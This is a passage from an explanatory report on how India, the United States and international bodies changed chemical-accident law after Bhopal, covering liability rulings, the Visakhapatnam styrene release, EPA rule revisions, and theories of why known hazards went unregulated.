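Parliament passed the Environment (Protection) Act in May 1986. India already had laws on water and air pollution, but these dealt mainly with routine discharges, and no authority had general power over hazardous substances. The new Act allowed the central government to make rules for handling such substances, and to close a plant or cut off its electricity and water. Breaking the Act could lead to five years in prison. The Act contained little about how to prevent a major accident and left that to later rules.

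In 1987, India added a chapter on hazardous processes to the Factories Act, and much of it matches what had gone wrong at Bhopal. The Bhopal plant had crowded settlements beside it, and the amendment let states appoint committees to appraise the site of a proposed hazardous factory. Residents had known nothing about MIC, and the amendment required companies to disclose their hazards to workers, officials and people living nearby, and to draw up an emergency plan. It also gave workers a right to warn of imminent danger. Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary had fired union leaders who complained about safety.

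The amendment also made it harder for senior people to avoid responsibility. The Act places most duties on a factory's "occupier", who in the case of a company now had to be a director. According to Besserman and Mentzer, breaking the main duties on hazardous processes could bring seven years in prison and a fine of 200,000 rupees, compared with two years and 100,000 rupees for an ordinary breach. They also cite an estimate that the Act does not cover 94 per cent of India's workforce. That figure exaggerates the gap in coverage for major accidents, because many of those people work on farms or in small businesses.

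### The 1989 rules and the European model

The Ministry of Environment & Forests set out the detailed duties in November 1989, five years after Bhopal, in *The Manufacture, Storage and Import of Hazardous Chemical Rules, 1989* (1989). The Rules are structured much like the first Seveso Directive and include the same provision for combining one operator's installations when they are less than 500 metres apart.

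The rules have three levels. An operator that uses any of 684 listed chemicals in an industrial process, in any quantity, must be able to show that it has identified its major-accident hazards and taken adequate steps against them. Above a first threshold quantity, it must also obtain approval for the site, write an emergency plan and tell its neighbours what to do in an accident. Above a second threshold, it must submit a safety report and commission an independent safety audit every year.

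| | India's rules, as amended | Seveso III |
|---|---|---|
| MIC threshold | 150 kg for all duties | 150 kg for all duties |
| Chlorine thresholds | 10 and 25 tonnes | 10 and 25 tonnes |
| Ammonia thresholds | 50 and 500 tonnes | 50 and 200 tonnes |
| Review of safety report | Every three years | Every five years |
| Test of on-site emergency plan | Every six months | Every three years |
| Test of off-site emergency plan | Every year | Every three years |
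| Inspection | Every year | Every year or every three years, depending on tier |

The Indian rules require more frequent checks than the European ones. But the Ministry of Environment & Forests added the yearly inspections, audits and drills only in 1994, when it amended the rules. The amendment also gave existing plants a year to submit their safety reports, so the deadline became October 1995, almost eleven years after Bhopal.

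In other respects the Indian rules are weaker. An operator does not have to add up the quantities of different named chemicals when checking them against the thresholds. A chemical works with 8 tonnes of chlorine and 20 tonnes of ammonia would be a lower-tier site in Europe, but in India it would be below the first threshold for each chemical. The rules also have no equivalent to the European duty to keep new housing away from existing plants, and they give residents no right to see a safety report.

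A less obvious weakness is in the thresholds for safety reports. The first group of toxic chemicals in the rules has 99 entries, but only two have such a threshold. These are MIC and phosgene, which the Bhopal plant had used to make its MIC, so the drafters seem to have had Bhopal in mind more than future accidents. The other 97 entries, including TCDD, have no threshold for safety reports. Read literally, the rules would require a plant that could produce a kilogram of TCDD to write an emergency plan, but would not require it to submit a safety report for any amount.

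The 1989 rules made the district collector, a district's chief administrator, responsible for planning for the area around a plant. A collector has many other duties and may know little about chemistry, so the Chemical Accidents (Emergency Planning, Preparedness and Response) Rules of 1996 provided for standing crisis groups. *Comparison of Global PSM Regulations* (Temme, Patel and Shetye, 2024), a student report from Purdue University, describes these groups at local, district and state level.

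### Absolute liability

On 4 December 1985, a year after Bhopal, oleum escaped from a Shriram factory in Delhi. Oleum is concentrated sulphuric acid containing dissolved sulphur trioxide, which gives off a choking mist. The lawyer M. C. Mehta had already asked the Supreme Court to order the company to move its hazardous plants away from the city's crowded streets. After the leak, the case also raised the question of who should compensate the people harmed.

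Until then, Indian courts had followed *Rylands v Fletcher*, an English decision of 1868. Under that rule, someone who brings a dangerous thing onto land for an unusual purpose must pay for the damage if it escapes, even if they were careful. Lawyers call this strict liability. It has several exceptions, including natural disasters, the act of a stranger and the victim's own fault. It also does not cover people injured on the site itself, because nothing has escaped.

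In *M.C. Mehta v. Union of India*, decided in December 1986, five judges led by Chief Justice P. N. Bhagwati held that a nineteenth-century rule did not suit modern hazardous industry and replaced it with absolute liability. Under the new rule, a company engaged in a hazardous activity must compensate everyone harmed by an accident, inside or outside the factory, with none of the exceptions that the older rule allowed.

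The judges gave two reasons. First, society should let a company profit from a dangerous process only if the company treats the cost of accidents as an overhead. Second, only the company has the means to discover the hazards and guard against them, and a neighbour can't be expected to work out which part of the process failed.

Absolute liability would have mattered a great deal at Bhopal, where nobody has established how the water entered the tank. Union Carbide came to blame a saboteur. Under strict liability, it could at least have tried to argue that the saboteur was a stranger, whose acts it was not liable for. Absolute liability allows no such defence, so the court would not need to decide how the water got in.

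The judges added that compensation should rise with the size and wealth of the company, so that it would deter large companies as well as small ones. This part is harder to defend, because two people with the same injury could receive very different sums depending on who injured them. But a payment that would ruin a small firm might have no effect on how a multinational runs its plants.

The ruling did little for Bhopal's victims. In 1988 the Madhya Pradesh High Court relied on it in ordering Union Carbide to pay 2.5 billion rupees in interim compensation. The company appealed, and the settlement of February 1989 ended the claim before any court had decided on liability. When the Supreme Court reviewed the settlement in 1991, it left the sum unchanged. Chief Justice Ranganath Misra also said that because the judges in 1986 had awarded no compensation, their statement on absolute liability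 was *obiter*, a remark that does not bind later courts. The Supreme Court rejected that view in 1996, in a case about toxic waste at Bichhri in Rajasthan, and treated absolute liability as binding.

The Public Liability Insurance Act of 1991 was meant to compensate victims sooner, because even a claimant who is certain to win may wait years for the money. It requires companies that handle hazardous substances to take out insurance, and it lets the district collector award a fixed sum without proof of fault. Victims can still sue for more. The original payment for a death was 25,000 rupees, a quarter of what Bhopal families received for a certified death.

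### The styrene release at Visakhapatnam

LG Polymers India, owned by South Korea's LG Chem, made polystyrene at Visakhapatnam on India's east coast. Styrene is a liquid whose molecules slowly join together on their own, giving off heat. To prevent a runaway reaction, operators keep it cool and add an inhibitor called TBC.

In the spring of 2020 the plant was idle because of India's COVID-19 lockdown, with more than 1,800 tonnes of styrene in a tank called M6. According to *The Styrene Vapour Release Accident at M/s LG Polymers India Pvt. Ltd* (2020), by a High-Power Committee the state government appointed, the styrene was poorly mixed, so the upper layers grew hot while the bottom stayed cool. The tank's only temperature sensor measured the bottom. At 2.50 a.m. on 7 May it read 17.4°C, far below the company's limit of 35°C, and about four minutes later vapour was pouring from the vents.

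The vapour spread to homes little more than 200 metres away. Twelve people died and 585 went to hospital.

The company had some warning that the reaction was under way, because the amount of polymer in the tank rose from early April and jumped towards the end of the month. Managers treated the figure as a measure of the styrene's quality and did nothing. They had no TBC in stock. Down To Earth's *Daily Court Digest* (2020) reports that workers had switched off the chillers at 5 p.m. the evening before, which was routine because nights were thought cool enough.

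The day after the release, the National Green Tribunal (2020), India's environmental court, noted that styrene is listed in the 1989 rules. It said that the rules required on-site and off-site emergency plans, and that the company appeared not to have complied. At a minimum, the company had to identify its major-accident hazards and take adequate steps against them, which it failed to do for tank M6.

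It is doubtful that the plant also had to send the authorities a safety report. Styrene has no threshold of its own. Because its vapour can ignite at about 31°C, the rules class it as a "highly flammable liquid", with thresholds of 2,500 and 20,000 tonnes. Tank M6 alone held less than 2,500 tonnes, though the site had other styrene tanks. On this reading, a plant could store ten times as much styrene as M6 held, close to people's homes, without having to submit a safety report or pay for a yearly independent audit. The High-Power Committee recommended compulsory yearly audits for hazardous plants near housing.

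The emergency planning at LG Polymers failed. The site plan covered fires and other accidents but not a release of styrene vapour from a tank, and the drills left this out too. The plant had a working siren that could be set off from 36 points, including one at the gate, but nobody used it. The company had not told its neighbours what to do.

A computer model in the committee's report puts the concentration 200 metres from the tank at 3,300 to 5,400 parts per million outdoors but only 146 to 240 indoors. The level considered immediately dangerous to life or health is 700. The committee warns that such models cannot give actual concentrations, but the difference is large enough to suggest that a warning to stay inside could have protected many people. A siren without that instruction might have sent them into the street.

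The Green Tribunal's own investigators agreed on much of this. Swarajya reports that they traced the accident to the company's inexperience in maintaining full, idle styrene tanks. IPEN, a network of campaign groups, quotes their phrase "gross human failure". *Vizag gas leak* (2020), an Associated Press report published by Firstpost, says the investigators found outdated tanks without temperature sensors, while the state's committee found one sensor in the wrong place. Inexperience is a poor excuse, because the company had been measuring the rise in polymer for a month.

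The state's committee concluded that LG Polymers was absolutely liable under the *Mehta* ruling. But the first large payments came from the state government, which gave each bereaved family 10 million rupees, 400 times the original payment for a death under the 1991 insurance law. The tribunal left another committee to decide the final compensation the company would pay. In July 2020, the day after the state's committee published its report, police arrested the company's chief executive and eleven others.

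### Inspectors and accident counts

The state's committee complained that India had "multiple strong laws" and too many agencies, but weak organisations to enforce the laws and no independent checks on compliance. The 1989 rules alone divide the work among ten authorities, from pollution boards to the chief inspectors of factories, mines and docks. The committee wanted a single factory safety board in each state and a central board to investigate every major factory accident. Temme and her co-authors also judge the Indian framework thorough on paper, but they think a shortage of resources and poor awareness in smaller plants weaken it, and that enforcement varies widely between states.

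Besserman and Mentzer report one inspector for every 506 factories in 2012. With about 325,000 registered factories, that implies some 640 inspectors. They compare the 263 staff of the central factory directorate with 2,100 federal inspectors in the United States, but the comparison understates India's numbers if most inspectors work for the states. In 2011 officials inspected nearly 122,000 factories, about 17,000 of them hazardous. Each inspector would have visited roughly 190 factories a year, or nearly one every working day. At that pace, an inspector could check that a plant had a siren and an emergency plan, but would have little time to check whether a storage tank's thermometer was in the right place.

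India's official accident counts are hard to use, and the disaster authority's count probably misses many smaller accidents. It lists 130 significant chemical accidents over a decade, with 259 deaths and 563 injuries. The Visakhapatnam release alone put more than 563 people in hospital. The 1989 rules count any incident that kills someone, on or off the site, as a major accident. Registered factories had 1,380 deaths from all causes in 2011. Most of these probably had nothing to do with chemicals, but even a small share of them would exceed the disaster authority's average of 26 deaths a year.

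### The law since November 2025

The Occupational Safety, Health and Working Conditions Code, which Parliament passed in 2020, repealed the Factories Act and twelve other national laws (Anhad Law, *Occupational Safety, Health and Working Conditions Code, 2020*, 2025). The Ministry of Labour and Employment (2025) brought the Code into effect on 21 November 2025.

The code keeps the special provisions on hazardous processes almost intact, including site appraisal committees, disclosure of hazards, emergency plans and the workers' right to warn of danger. But a plant that uses power now counts as a factory only if it has at least 20 workers, up from 10. This may matter for chemical safety, because a small workforce can run a plant with a large stock of chemicals.

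The code did not repeal the 1989 and 1996 rules, because the government had made them under the Environment (Protection) Act. The threshold quantities, safety reports and crisis groups therefore remain. But in 2023 Parliament reduced the penalties for breaking these rules, replacing prison terms for most breaches of the Act with fines of up to 1.5 million rupees. The government argued that the threat of prison for technical breaches discouraged business.

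The government defends the 2020 code on similar grounds. PIB's *Occupational Safety, Health and Working Conditions (OSH) Code, 2020* (2025), from the government's press office, says that replacing thirteen laws with one will bring uniformity and balance workers' rights with a better business climate. Some unions asked for the new labour codes to be phased in, according to Outlook India's *Four Labour Codes Passed In 2020 Take Effect* (2025).

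They had a practical reason to worry about the timing, because the code took effect before most of the detailed rules were ready. Lexplosion's *Major Compliance-related Changes under the Occupational Safety, Health and Working Conditions Code* found that only two states, Gujarat and Arunachal Pradesh, had issued their rules. DLA Piper's *New Labour Codes usher in a new era of compliance (update)* reported that the central rules were still not in force on 9 February 2026.

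The Visakhapatnam inquiry gives some support to the government's case for simpler law, because it also blamed the number of laws and agencies. But the code merged only labour laws. Pollution boards, explosives officials and district collectors keep their separate roles in preventing and planning for chemical accidents, and the code did not create the single safety regulator that the inquiry recommended.

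## What did Bhopal change in the United States and in international practice?

Soon after the Bhopal disaster, Union Carbide stopped making MIC at its similar plant in Institute, West Virginia. A House subcommittee held a hearing on Bhopal on 12 December 1984, nine days after the release. Two days later, Representative Henry Waxman of California took another subcommittee to West Virginia to ask whether the same thing could happen at Institute.

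In January 1985 Waxman published Union Carbide's September 1984 safety survey of its Institute plant, which warned about water in the MIC tanks. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) counted 28 MIC leaks there in five years, most of them small. The company spent about $5 million on safety improvements and restarted production in May.

On 11 August 1985 the plant released a cloud of aldicarb oxime, an ingredient of another pesticide. About 100 people went to hospital, according to the National Research Council, and nobody died. The MIC tanks were not involved, so the leak showed little about them. But after the leak, fewer people believed Union Carbide's argument that better equipment and training made its American plant a different case from Bhopal.

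### The right-to-know law of 1986

Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in October 1986. The National Research Council attributes it to both Bhopal and the leak at Institute, West Virginia. As with the Seveso Directive, some of the law's ideas predated the accidents. Philadelphia had passed a right-to-know law in 1981 and New Jersey in 1983.

In December 1985 the House approved one part of the Act, a broad duty on companies to report their routine emissions of toxic chemicals, by only 212 votes to 211. That part had the least to do with major accidents, so the narrow vote does not show that Congress was reluctant to plan for another Bhopal.

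The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986 required companies to disclose the hazardous chemicals they held and local authorities to plan for accidental releases, but it did not require any company to make its plant safer. Each state had to appoint an emergency commission and local planning committees. Companies send these bodies and the fire department a yearly inventory of hazardous chemicals, and must report any significant toxic release to state and local officials. Many manufacturers also report their routine emissions each year for the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database. A company that wants to keep a chemical's identity secret needs EPA's approval.

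The 1982 Seveso Directive let the authorities decide what residents needed to know. From the late 1980s, Americans could ask to see a local plant's chemical inventory, long before Seveso III gave Europeans a comparable right. The committees were the weak point because Congress gave them duties without regular funding. The inventory system is still in use. In June 2026 EPA updated the hazard categories on the forms, with compliance due from January 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EPA Conforms EPCRA Hazardous Chemical Inventory Reporting Requirements* (2026).

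### The Texas explosions and the law of 1990

Federal rules on preventing accidents came later, after two explosions near Houston. On 23 October 1989 flammable gas escaped from a reactor at Phillips Petroleum's plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, while contractors were clearing a blockage. The gas exploded and killed 23 workers. On 5 July 1990 a waste-water tank exploded at ARCO Chemical's plant in nearby Channelview and killed 17.

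OSHA, the workplace safety agency, published a draft standard on process safety twelve days after the Channelview explosion. It could not have written the draft in that time, but it had been studying chemical plants since Bhopal. The Senate committee's report on its clean-air bill came out on 20 December 1989, two months after the Pasadena explosion, and the accident provisions became law in the Clean Air Act Amendments of November 1990. Bhopal had started the work, and the explosions in Texas made it harder to postpone. The explosions may also explain why Congress wanted rules from both OSHA and EPA, since everyone killed had been working on the sites.

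The 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments gave every owner of a plant handling extremely hazardous substances, in any quantity, a general duty to identify the plant's hazards and prevent releases. They also required OSHA and EPA to write detailed rules, and created the Chemical Safety Board to investigate accidents.

OSHA's Process Safety Management standard followed in February 1992. It has 14 elements, most of them management tasks. The central one is a process hazard analysis, in which a team identifies what could go wrong in a process and what would stop it. Another, management of change, requires a written procedure for altering a plant, which might have caught the problem with the temporary pipe at Flixborough. The employer must also tell contractors about the hazards of the process, start investigating any near miss within 48 hours, and audit its own compliance at least every three years.

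Congress gave EPA until November 1993 to issue its rule, the Risk Management Program. EPA issued it in June 1996, according to *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), the agency's latest proposal to change the programme, and companies then had three years to comply. American plants therefore did not have to assess how their worst possible release could harm their neighbours until 1999, more than fourteen years after Bhopal.

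The Chemical Safety Board became operational in 1998, also eight years after Congress created it, according to its *Budget Request FY 2027*.

### A chlorine site under American law

Imagine a private company that makes bleach in a small town. It employs 30 people and buys chlorine in steel containers that hold 2,000 pounds each. The federal rules apply at different quantities:

| Chlorine held | Rule | Main duties |
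|---|---|---|
| 100 pounds (45 kg) | 1986 right-to-know law | Take part in local emergency planning and file a yearly inventory |
| 1,500 pounds (680 kg) | OSHA's process-safety standard | Analyse the hazards and manage the process to protect workers |
| 2,500 pounds (1.1 tonnes) | EPA's Risk Management Program | Estimate the harm outside the site and file a plan with EPA |

With one container, the company comes under the first two rules. If it puts a second container next to the first, the two count as one process, the total reaches 4,000 pounds, and EPA's programme applies as well. In Europe the same site would be outside the Seveso regime, which starts at 10 tonnes of chlorine.

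The company must now estimate how far a harmful concentration of gas would travel in the worst case, and how many people live within that distance, assuming that one full container empties in ten minutes in a light wind that barely disperses the gas. EPA sorts processes into three programmes. Program 1 has few requirements and is open to processes with no homes, schools or other public places within the worst-case distance and no recent accident with effects outside the site. The bleach works has homes nearby and falls under OSHA's standard, so it goes into Program 3, the strictest, where its prevention duties are almost identical to OSHA's. The company summarises everything in a risk management plan, which it must revise at least every five years.

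The bleach company can send EPA its plan and begin work without waiting for anyone to approve it. In Europe, a new upper-tier site cannot start up until the authority has examined its safety report. The bleach company may also go many years without an inspection, because neither OSHA nor EPA has to inspect such sites at fixed intervals.

If more than 10 pounds of chlorine escapes and could reach people outside the plant, the company must notify the authorities immediately. If someone dies or is admitted to hospital, the company must also tell the Chemical Safety Board within eight hours. The Board can investigate and make recommendations, but it cannot issue fines or orders.

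American thresholds can be less strict than European ones. EPA's threshold for MIC is 10,000 pounds, about 4.5 tonnes, whereas Seveso III applies from 150 kg. A plant with 4 tonnes of MIC would have to comply with OSHA's standard and the right-to-know law, but EPA would not require it to estimate the effects of a worst-case release on its neighbours.

American law also left companies free to keep large stocks. According to the National Research Council, DuPont began making MIC at La Porte, Texas, in 1985 and used it without storing any. The Institute plant continued to store it. In 2008, when Bayer CropScience owned the plant, an explosion close to an MIC tank killed two workers. The tank did not rupture, and Bayer gave up MIC in 2011, although no federal rule required it to.

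### West, Texas, and thirteen years of revisions

On 17 April 2013 a fire broke out at a fertiliser company in West, Texas. About twenty minutes later its ammonium nitrate exploded, killing 15 people, most of them volunteer firefighters and others who had come to help. Ammonium nitrate was on neither OSHA's list nor EPA's, and the company's risk management plan covered only its ammonia tanks. The company had reported the ammonium nitrate to the authorities in its yearly inventory under the 1986 law, but the Chemical Safety Board found that the firefighters did not know enough about the danger of an explosion.

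President Obama ordered a review of chemical safety that August. The result was a rule that EPA published on 13 January 2017, a week before he left office. The 2017 rule required three things of the more hazardous plants that they had not had to do before:

- Refineries, paper mills and chemical manufacturers would have to study whether they could use safer substances or processes.
- After an accident, an outside auditor would have to check the plant's compliance.
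- Companies would have to give the public more information about their chemicals.

The accident led to stricter rules for substances already on EPA's list, but the rule did not add ammonium nitrate, the substance that exploded. No later revision has added it.

The 2017 rule never had much effect because EPA rescinded most of its new prevention duties in December 2019, under the first Trump administration, before companies had to comply with them. In March 2024, under President Biden, EPA restored those duties and also required some refineries and chemical plants to adopt at least one practicable safety measure from their study, instead of only writing the study. Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* (2026) gives 10 May 2027 as the compliance date for the main provisions. Minovi (2026), in *EPA, “Common Sense” is Protecting Communities and Workers from Chemical Disasters*, calls the process a "never-ending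 game of ping pong". She campaigns for stronger rules, but companies planning investments could reasonably make the same complaint.

On 24 February 2026 EPA proposed to withdraw or weaken most of the 2024 changes. Only new processes in Program 3 would need a study of safer technology, because EPA thinks such studies work best at the design stage. The imaginary bleach works, as a chemical manufacturer, must complete a study by May 2027 under the 2024 rule, but under the proposal it would not need one unless it added a process. The National Law Review's *EPA Proposes to Revise RMP Regulations (Again)* (2026) describes two options for outside audits. EPA would either drop the requirement, or limit it to sites with two reportable accidents in five years and end it after ten years.

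Companies would also no longer have to answer residents' requests for information about their chemicals. Instead, EPA would publish information through an online tool with no map and a limited search function. The agency cites security. Public access has been disputed since 1999, when Congress restricted access to the worst-case estimates in the plans.

EPA expects the proposal to save about $240 million a year, roughly 70 per cent of it because companies would no longer have to implement safer technology. The agency wants to remove burdens where no specific data show that the rules reduce accidents. Mondaq's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements* (2026) reports that EPA also points to a fall in accidents before the 2024 rule.

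The demand for data is hard to meet because plants have never had to comply with the national duty to study safer technology, so nobody can have measured its effect. New Jersey and Contra Costa County in California have had similar duties for years, and evidence from there would be a better test. EPA has a stronger point about duplication. Congress told it in 1990 to coordinate with OSHA, and a firm that has to do nearly the same analysis under two sets of rules gains little from the second analysis.

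The Chemical Safety Board warned that the rollback would be "a significant step backwards", according to WTOP News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia’s chemical disasters* (2026).

Mondaq reported that EPA expected to publish a final rule in late 2026. Earthjustice, a campaign group, still described the rollback as a proposal in *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention* (2026), a page dated 24 September, and no final rule had appeared by early December. Companies will have to comply with the 2024 rule in May 2027 unless EPA finishes the rollback in time or postpones the deadline. A final rollback would probably be challenged in court. Judges held in 2018 that EPA may change the programme's requirements only if the change is not arbitrary.

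### The fight over the Board's funding

The Chemical Safety Board has fewer than 50 employees and a budget of about $14 million. President Trump has proposed closing it in six budgets, most recently in April 2026. The White House argues that it duplicates the work of EPA and OSHA. Jordan Barab, a former deputy head of OSHA, told WTOP News that those agencies mainly look for breaches of existing rules, while the Board investigates why an accident happened. This difference matters most where the rules have a gap, as they did at West, because a company can follow every applicable rule and still have an explosion.

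Congress refused the first five requests. Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding* (2026) reports that both chambers voted by large majorities to give the Board $14 million for fiscal year 2026. For 2027, a House subcommittee proposed cutting this by about 41 per cent, to $8.2 million.

On 26 May 2026, a tank ruptured at a pulp and paper mill in Longview, Washington, and killed 11 people. Chemical Processing's *Congress Considers Drastic Budget Cuts to Chemical Safety Board* (2026) notes that the congresswoman for Longview sat on the full appropriations committee and promised to fight for the board's funding. The committee approved $14 million about a week after the accident, according to KIRO 7's *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board at risk of losing funding* (2026).

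The budget cut might have failed even without the deaths at Longview, because the House had proposed the same $8.2 million a year earlier and the Board had still ended up with $14 million.

The Board's budget for 2027 was not settled by the autumn. The National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026) describes a temporary law, signed on 2 September, that funds federal agencies until 11 December 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still releasing bills for the 2027 fiscal year in mid-November.

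### What the industry did for itself

Companies acted before Congress did. In February 1985, two months after Bhopal, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers began an initiative on process safety. By September it had set up the Center for Chemical Process Safety, with close to 40 companies as founding members. The centre publishes guidelines on subjects such as hazard analysis and the storage of toxic materials. In 1989 it set out 12 elements of process safety management, including management of change, incident investigation and audits. OSHA's 1992 standard includes all three, so it made compulsory some of what the leading companies had already agreed was good practice.

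The industry's other response was Responsible Care, a programme that Canada's chemical producers began in 1985 and the American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted in 1988. Members had to commit to a set of principles and to codes of practice on matters such as pollution, process safety and talking to neighbours, and they assessed their own progress. Companies in the association had to join the programme, but in the programme's first decade the association expelled no company for failing to follow the codes.

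Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed American chemical firms from 1987 to 1996 using the Toxics Release Inventory, which the 1986 Act had created. They weighted each release by its toxicity, because weight in pounds alone would have been misleading. They then compared each factory's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business, to see whether a firm polluted more than similar firms and whether it improved faster after joining.

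Firms with higher emissions relative to their sector were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members did not improve faster than non-members, and some results suggest they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that without penalties, some firms could use membership to improve their reputation while changing little.

The industry answered, correctly, that members' total emissions had fallen a long way since 1988. But non-members had also cut theirs, which is why King and Lenox had compared the two groups. The more substantial reply came in the 2000s, when the association, by then the American Chemistry Council, changed the programme to require members to publish performance figures and have independent auditors certify their management systems. This dealt with part of the criticism, though the auditors work for the companies they certify.

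King and Lenox measured routine pollution, but a firm that is poor at reducing emissions can still be good at preventing explosions. Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran studied accidents directly in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), using data on 1,867 firms and their 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that Responsible Care reduced the likelihood of an accident by about 69 per cent. Firms choose whether to join, so if careful firms are more likely to do so, a simple comparison of members and non-members could overstate the programme's effect. To correct for this, they used characteristics of other firms that affect a firm's decision to join but that they assumed do not affect its accidents. If that assumption is wrong, the estimate could be too high or too low.

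The two studies are compatible. Members had more reason to follow the code on process safety than the one on pollution, because an explosion can destroy a company's own plant, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people.

### International instruments

Bhopal also raised the question of what a company or its home government owed to people living near a plant abroad. National laws could not settle this, and the international response was a mixture of guidance and treaties.

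The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published guiding principles on chemical accidents in 1992 and revised them in 2003 and 2023. The principles are non-binding advice to companies, authorities and communities on prevention and emergency planning. In 1988 the United Nations Environment Programme, with help from the chemical industry, launched APELL (Awareness and Preparedness for Emergencies at Local Level), a ten-step method for a plant's managers, local officials and residents to write and test an emergency plan together. APELL is also voluntary, but it suits places where the government has few inspectors, because a town can start without a new law.

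The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which also includes North America and Central Asia, adopted its Convention on the Transboundary Effects of Industrial Accidents in Helsinki in 1992. The convention covers accidents whose effects could cross a border, like the Sandoz fire on the Rhine. Governments must identify the plants that could cause such an accident, tell neighbouring countries about them and prepare jointly for emergencies. The convention came into force in 2000 and has about forty parties, including the European Union and most of its members. The United States signed it but has not ratified it. India is not a party, and the convention would not have covered Bhopal anyway because the gas did not cross a border.

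The International Labour Organization's Convention 174, adopted in 1993, is closer to the Seveso model and applies even if an accident stays within one country. Employers must identify and notify major-hazard installations and write safety reports. Governments must keep such installations apart from housing and have emergency plans for the surrounding area. An exporting country that has banned a substance or process because it could cause a major accident must make the ban and its reasons known to any importing country. This rule would not have helped Bhopal much, because the United States had not banned MIC and Union Carbide was making it at Institute.

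Convention 174 has been in force since 1997, but only around twenty countries have ratified it. India ratified it in 2008. The United States, Britain and Germany have not, though all three already had their own major-accident rules.

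## Why did known chemical hazards go without specific rules for so long?

The first Seveso Directive, which European ministers adopted in June 1982, listed methyl isocyanate (MIC) as a dangerous substance, with a threshold of 1 tonne. When about 40 tonnes escaped at Bhopal two and a half years later, India had no such list. Unlike their European counterparts, Indian legislators had not yet accepted the hazard as a reason to act.

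### Known to whom?

A hazard can be "known" in three senses: specialists in firms understand it, regulators (the officials who inspect plants and draft detailed rules) have learned of it, or legislators have accepted it as a reason to pass a law. Many years can separate these stages, and each delay has different causes.

Italian regulators learned about the TCDD hazard only after the accident, although several firms had seen workers fall ill and a chemist had published the reaction by 1971. British regulators knew about large stocks of flammable material by 1967, when the Chief Inspector of Factories wrote about them, but Parliament did not impose a general duty until 1974, and the notification rules did not take effect until 1983.

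Both delays occurred at Bhopal. Union Carbide's designers knew that water was dangerous if it got into stored methyl isocyanate (MIC), but nobody has shown that any Indian official knew this. The local government knew about some of the plant's other problems and did little about them.

ICMESA's chemists knew that an overheated batch would produce TCDD, but not that a batch could overheat with the steam turned off. To prescribe equipment, legislators have to anticipate how an accident will start, but to set rules based on threshold quantities, they need to know only that a substance is dangerous and that a site has a lot of it. They could therefore have written a law like the Seveso Directive long before anyone understood the reaction at Seveso.

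### Secrecy and the factory fence

The rules may have come late because firms kept what they knew to themselves. If so, we would expect legislators to have acted soon after the facts came out. The ICMESA case fits this explanation well. The plant's neighbours did not know what it made and had no right to find out, and members of the European Parliament demanded action as soon as the dioxin became public.

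But secrecy cannot explain the delay where the facts had already been published. The Robens committee warned publicly about large stocks of dangerous materials in 1972, two years before Flixborough. Rajkumar Keswani's first articles about the Bhopal plant appeared two years before the disaster there. Neither warning led to a specific rule before the accident.

A second possibility is that no authority was responsible for people beyond the factory fence. If so, any hazard with its own authority should have been regulated early. This holds for explosives, as Britain licensed explosives factories and kept them away from houses from 1875. But several authorities had relevant powers and made little use of them. Italian law let officials keep unhealthy industries away from homes, Indian states could refuse to approve a factory's site, and the council at Flixborough had licensed only a small fraction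 of the flammable liquid there.

Gaps in regulation can remain even when two authorities are responsible for a hazard. PBS reported on a federal audit of how the United States controlled ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser ingredient that can explode. OSHA rarely inspected sites that stored it, partly because it relied on EPA's rules, which did not list ammonium nitrate as hazardous. OSHA had its own storage requirements from the 1970s, but many fertiliser companies thought these applied only to makers of explosives. In more than forty years, OSHA cited only one facility for breaking them, in Florida in 1997, after an employee complained.

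The lack of an authority is therefore a good explanation for why nobody looked at ICMESA's reactor, but it does not explain why authorities with adequate powers failed to use them.

### Costs, benefits and jobs

The political scientist James Q. Wilson offered an explanation in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). When a rule imposes costs on a few firms and spreads the benefits over many people, each firm has a strong reason to fight it, while each member of the public gains too little to campaign for it. Wilson expected such rules to pass only when a skilled advocate, whom he called a policy entrepreneur, mobilised the public, often helped by a scandal or crisis.

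In 1988 Ludwig Krämer, a senior lawyer in the European Commission's environment department, similarly wrote that environmental law affected everyone but that no group had a vested interest in seeing it enforced. Entrepreneurs of the kind Wilson described included Henry Waxman, who published Union Carbide's safety survey after Bhopal, and Vera Squarcialupi, an Italian communist in the European Parliament who began pressing the Commission in 1984 about countries that had not applied the Seveso Directive.

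The theory fits major accidents less well than it fits air pollution, because the people who gain most from the rules live close together around the plant and can organise. At Manfredonia in southern Italy, an accident three months after Seveso had put 150 people in hospital with arsenic poisoning. When a ship carrying toxic waste was sent to the town's incinerator in 1988, 40,000 residents protested in the streets. Neighbours of another Italian plant, in the Bormida valley, collected 12,000 signatures for a petition to the European Parliament. Once the Commission began to encourage complaints about breaches of environmental law, the number it registered rose from ten in 1982 to 525 in 1989.

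But these campaigns came late. Residents can't campaign against a hazard they have never heard of, so secrecy may explain part of what Wilson attributes to weak incentives. His account also leaves out firms and governments that want regulation. Italy pressed for the directive in 1979, partly because common European rules would protect its chemical industry from competitors with lower safety costs.

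Governments may also delay rules because they fear losing an employer. At Bhopal, this fear affected the national government as well as the local authorities, though it should matter most where one plant supports a whole town.

Fear of job losses can affect people who live near a plant as well as the authorities. After the fatal explosion at Beek in 1975, the Dutch government considered restricting building around hazardous plants. DSM, which owned the Beek works, negotiated an exemption that it said would protect 6,000 jobs in a region where the coal mines had closed. Residents of nearby Geleen also protested against the plan because it would have stopped new building in their town.

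The fear of losing jobs does not explain the lack of specific rules at Seveso. Officials there did not know that the ICMESA plant was dangerous, so they could not have been protecting it from safety rules.

### What a clean record proves

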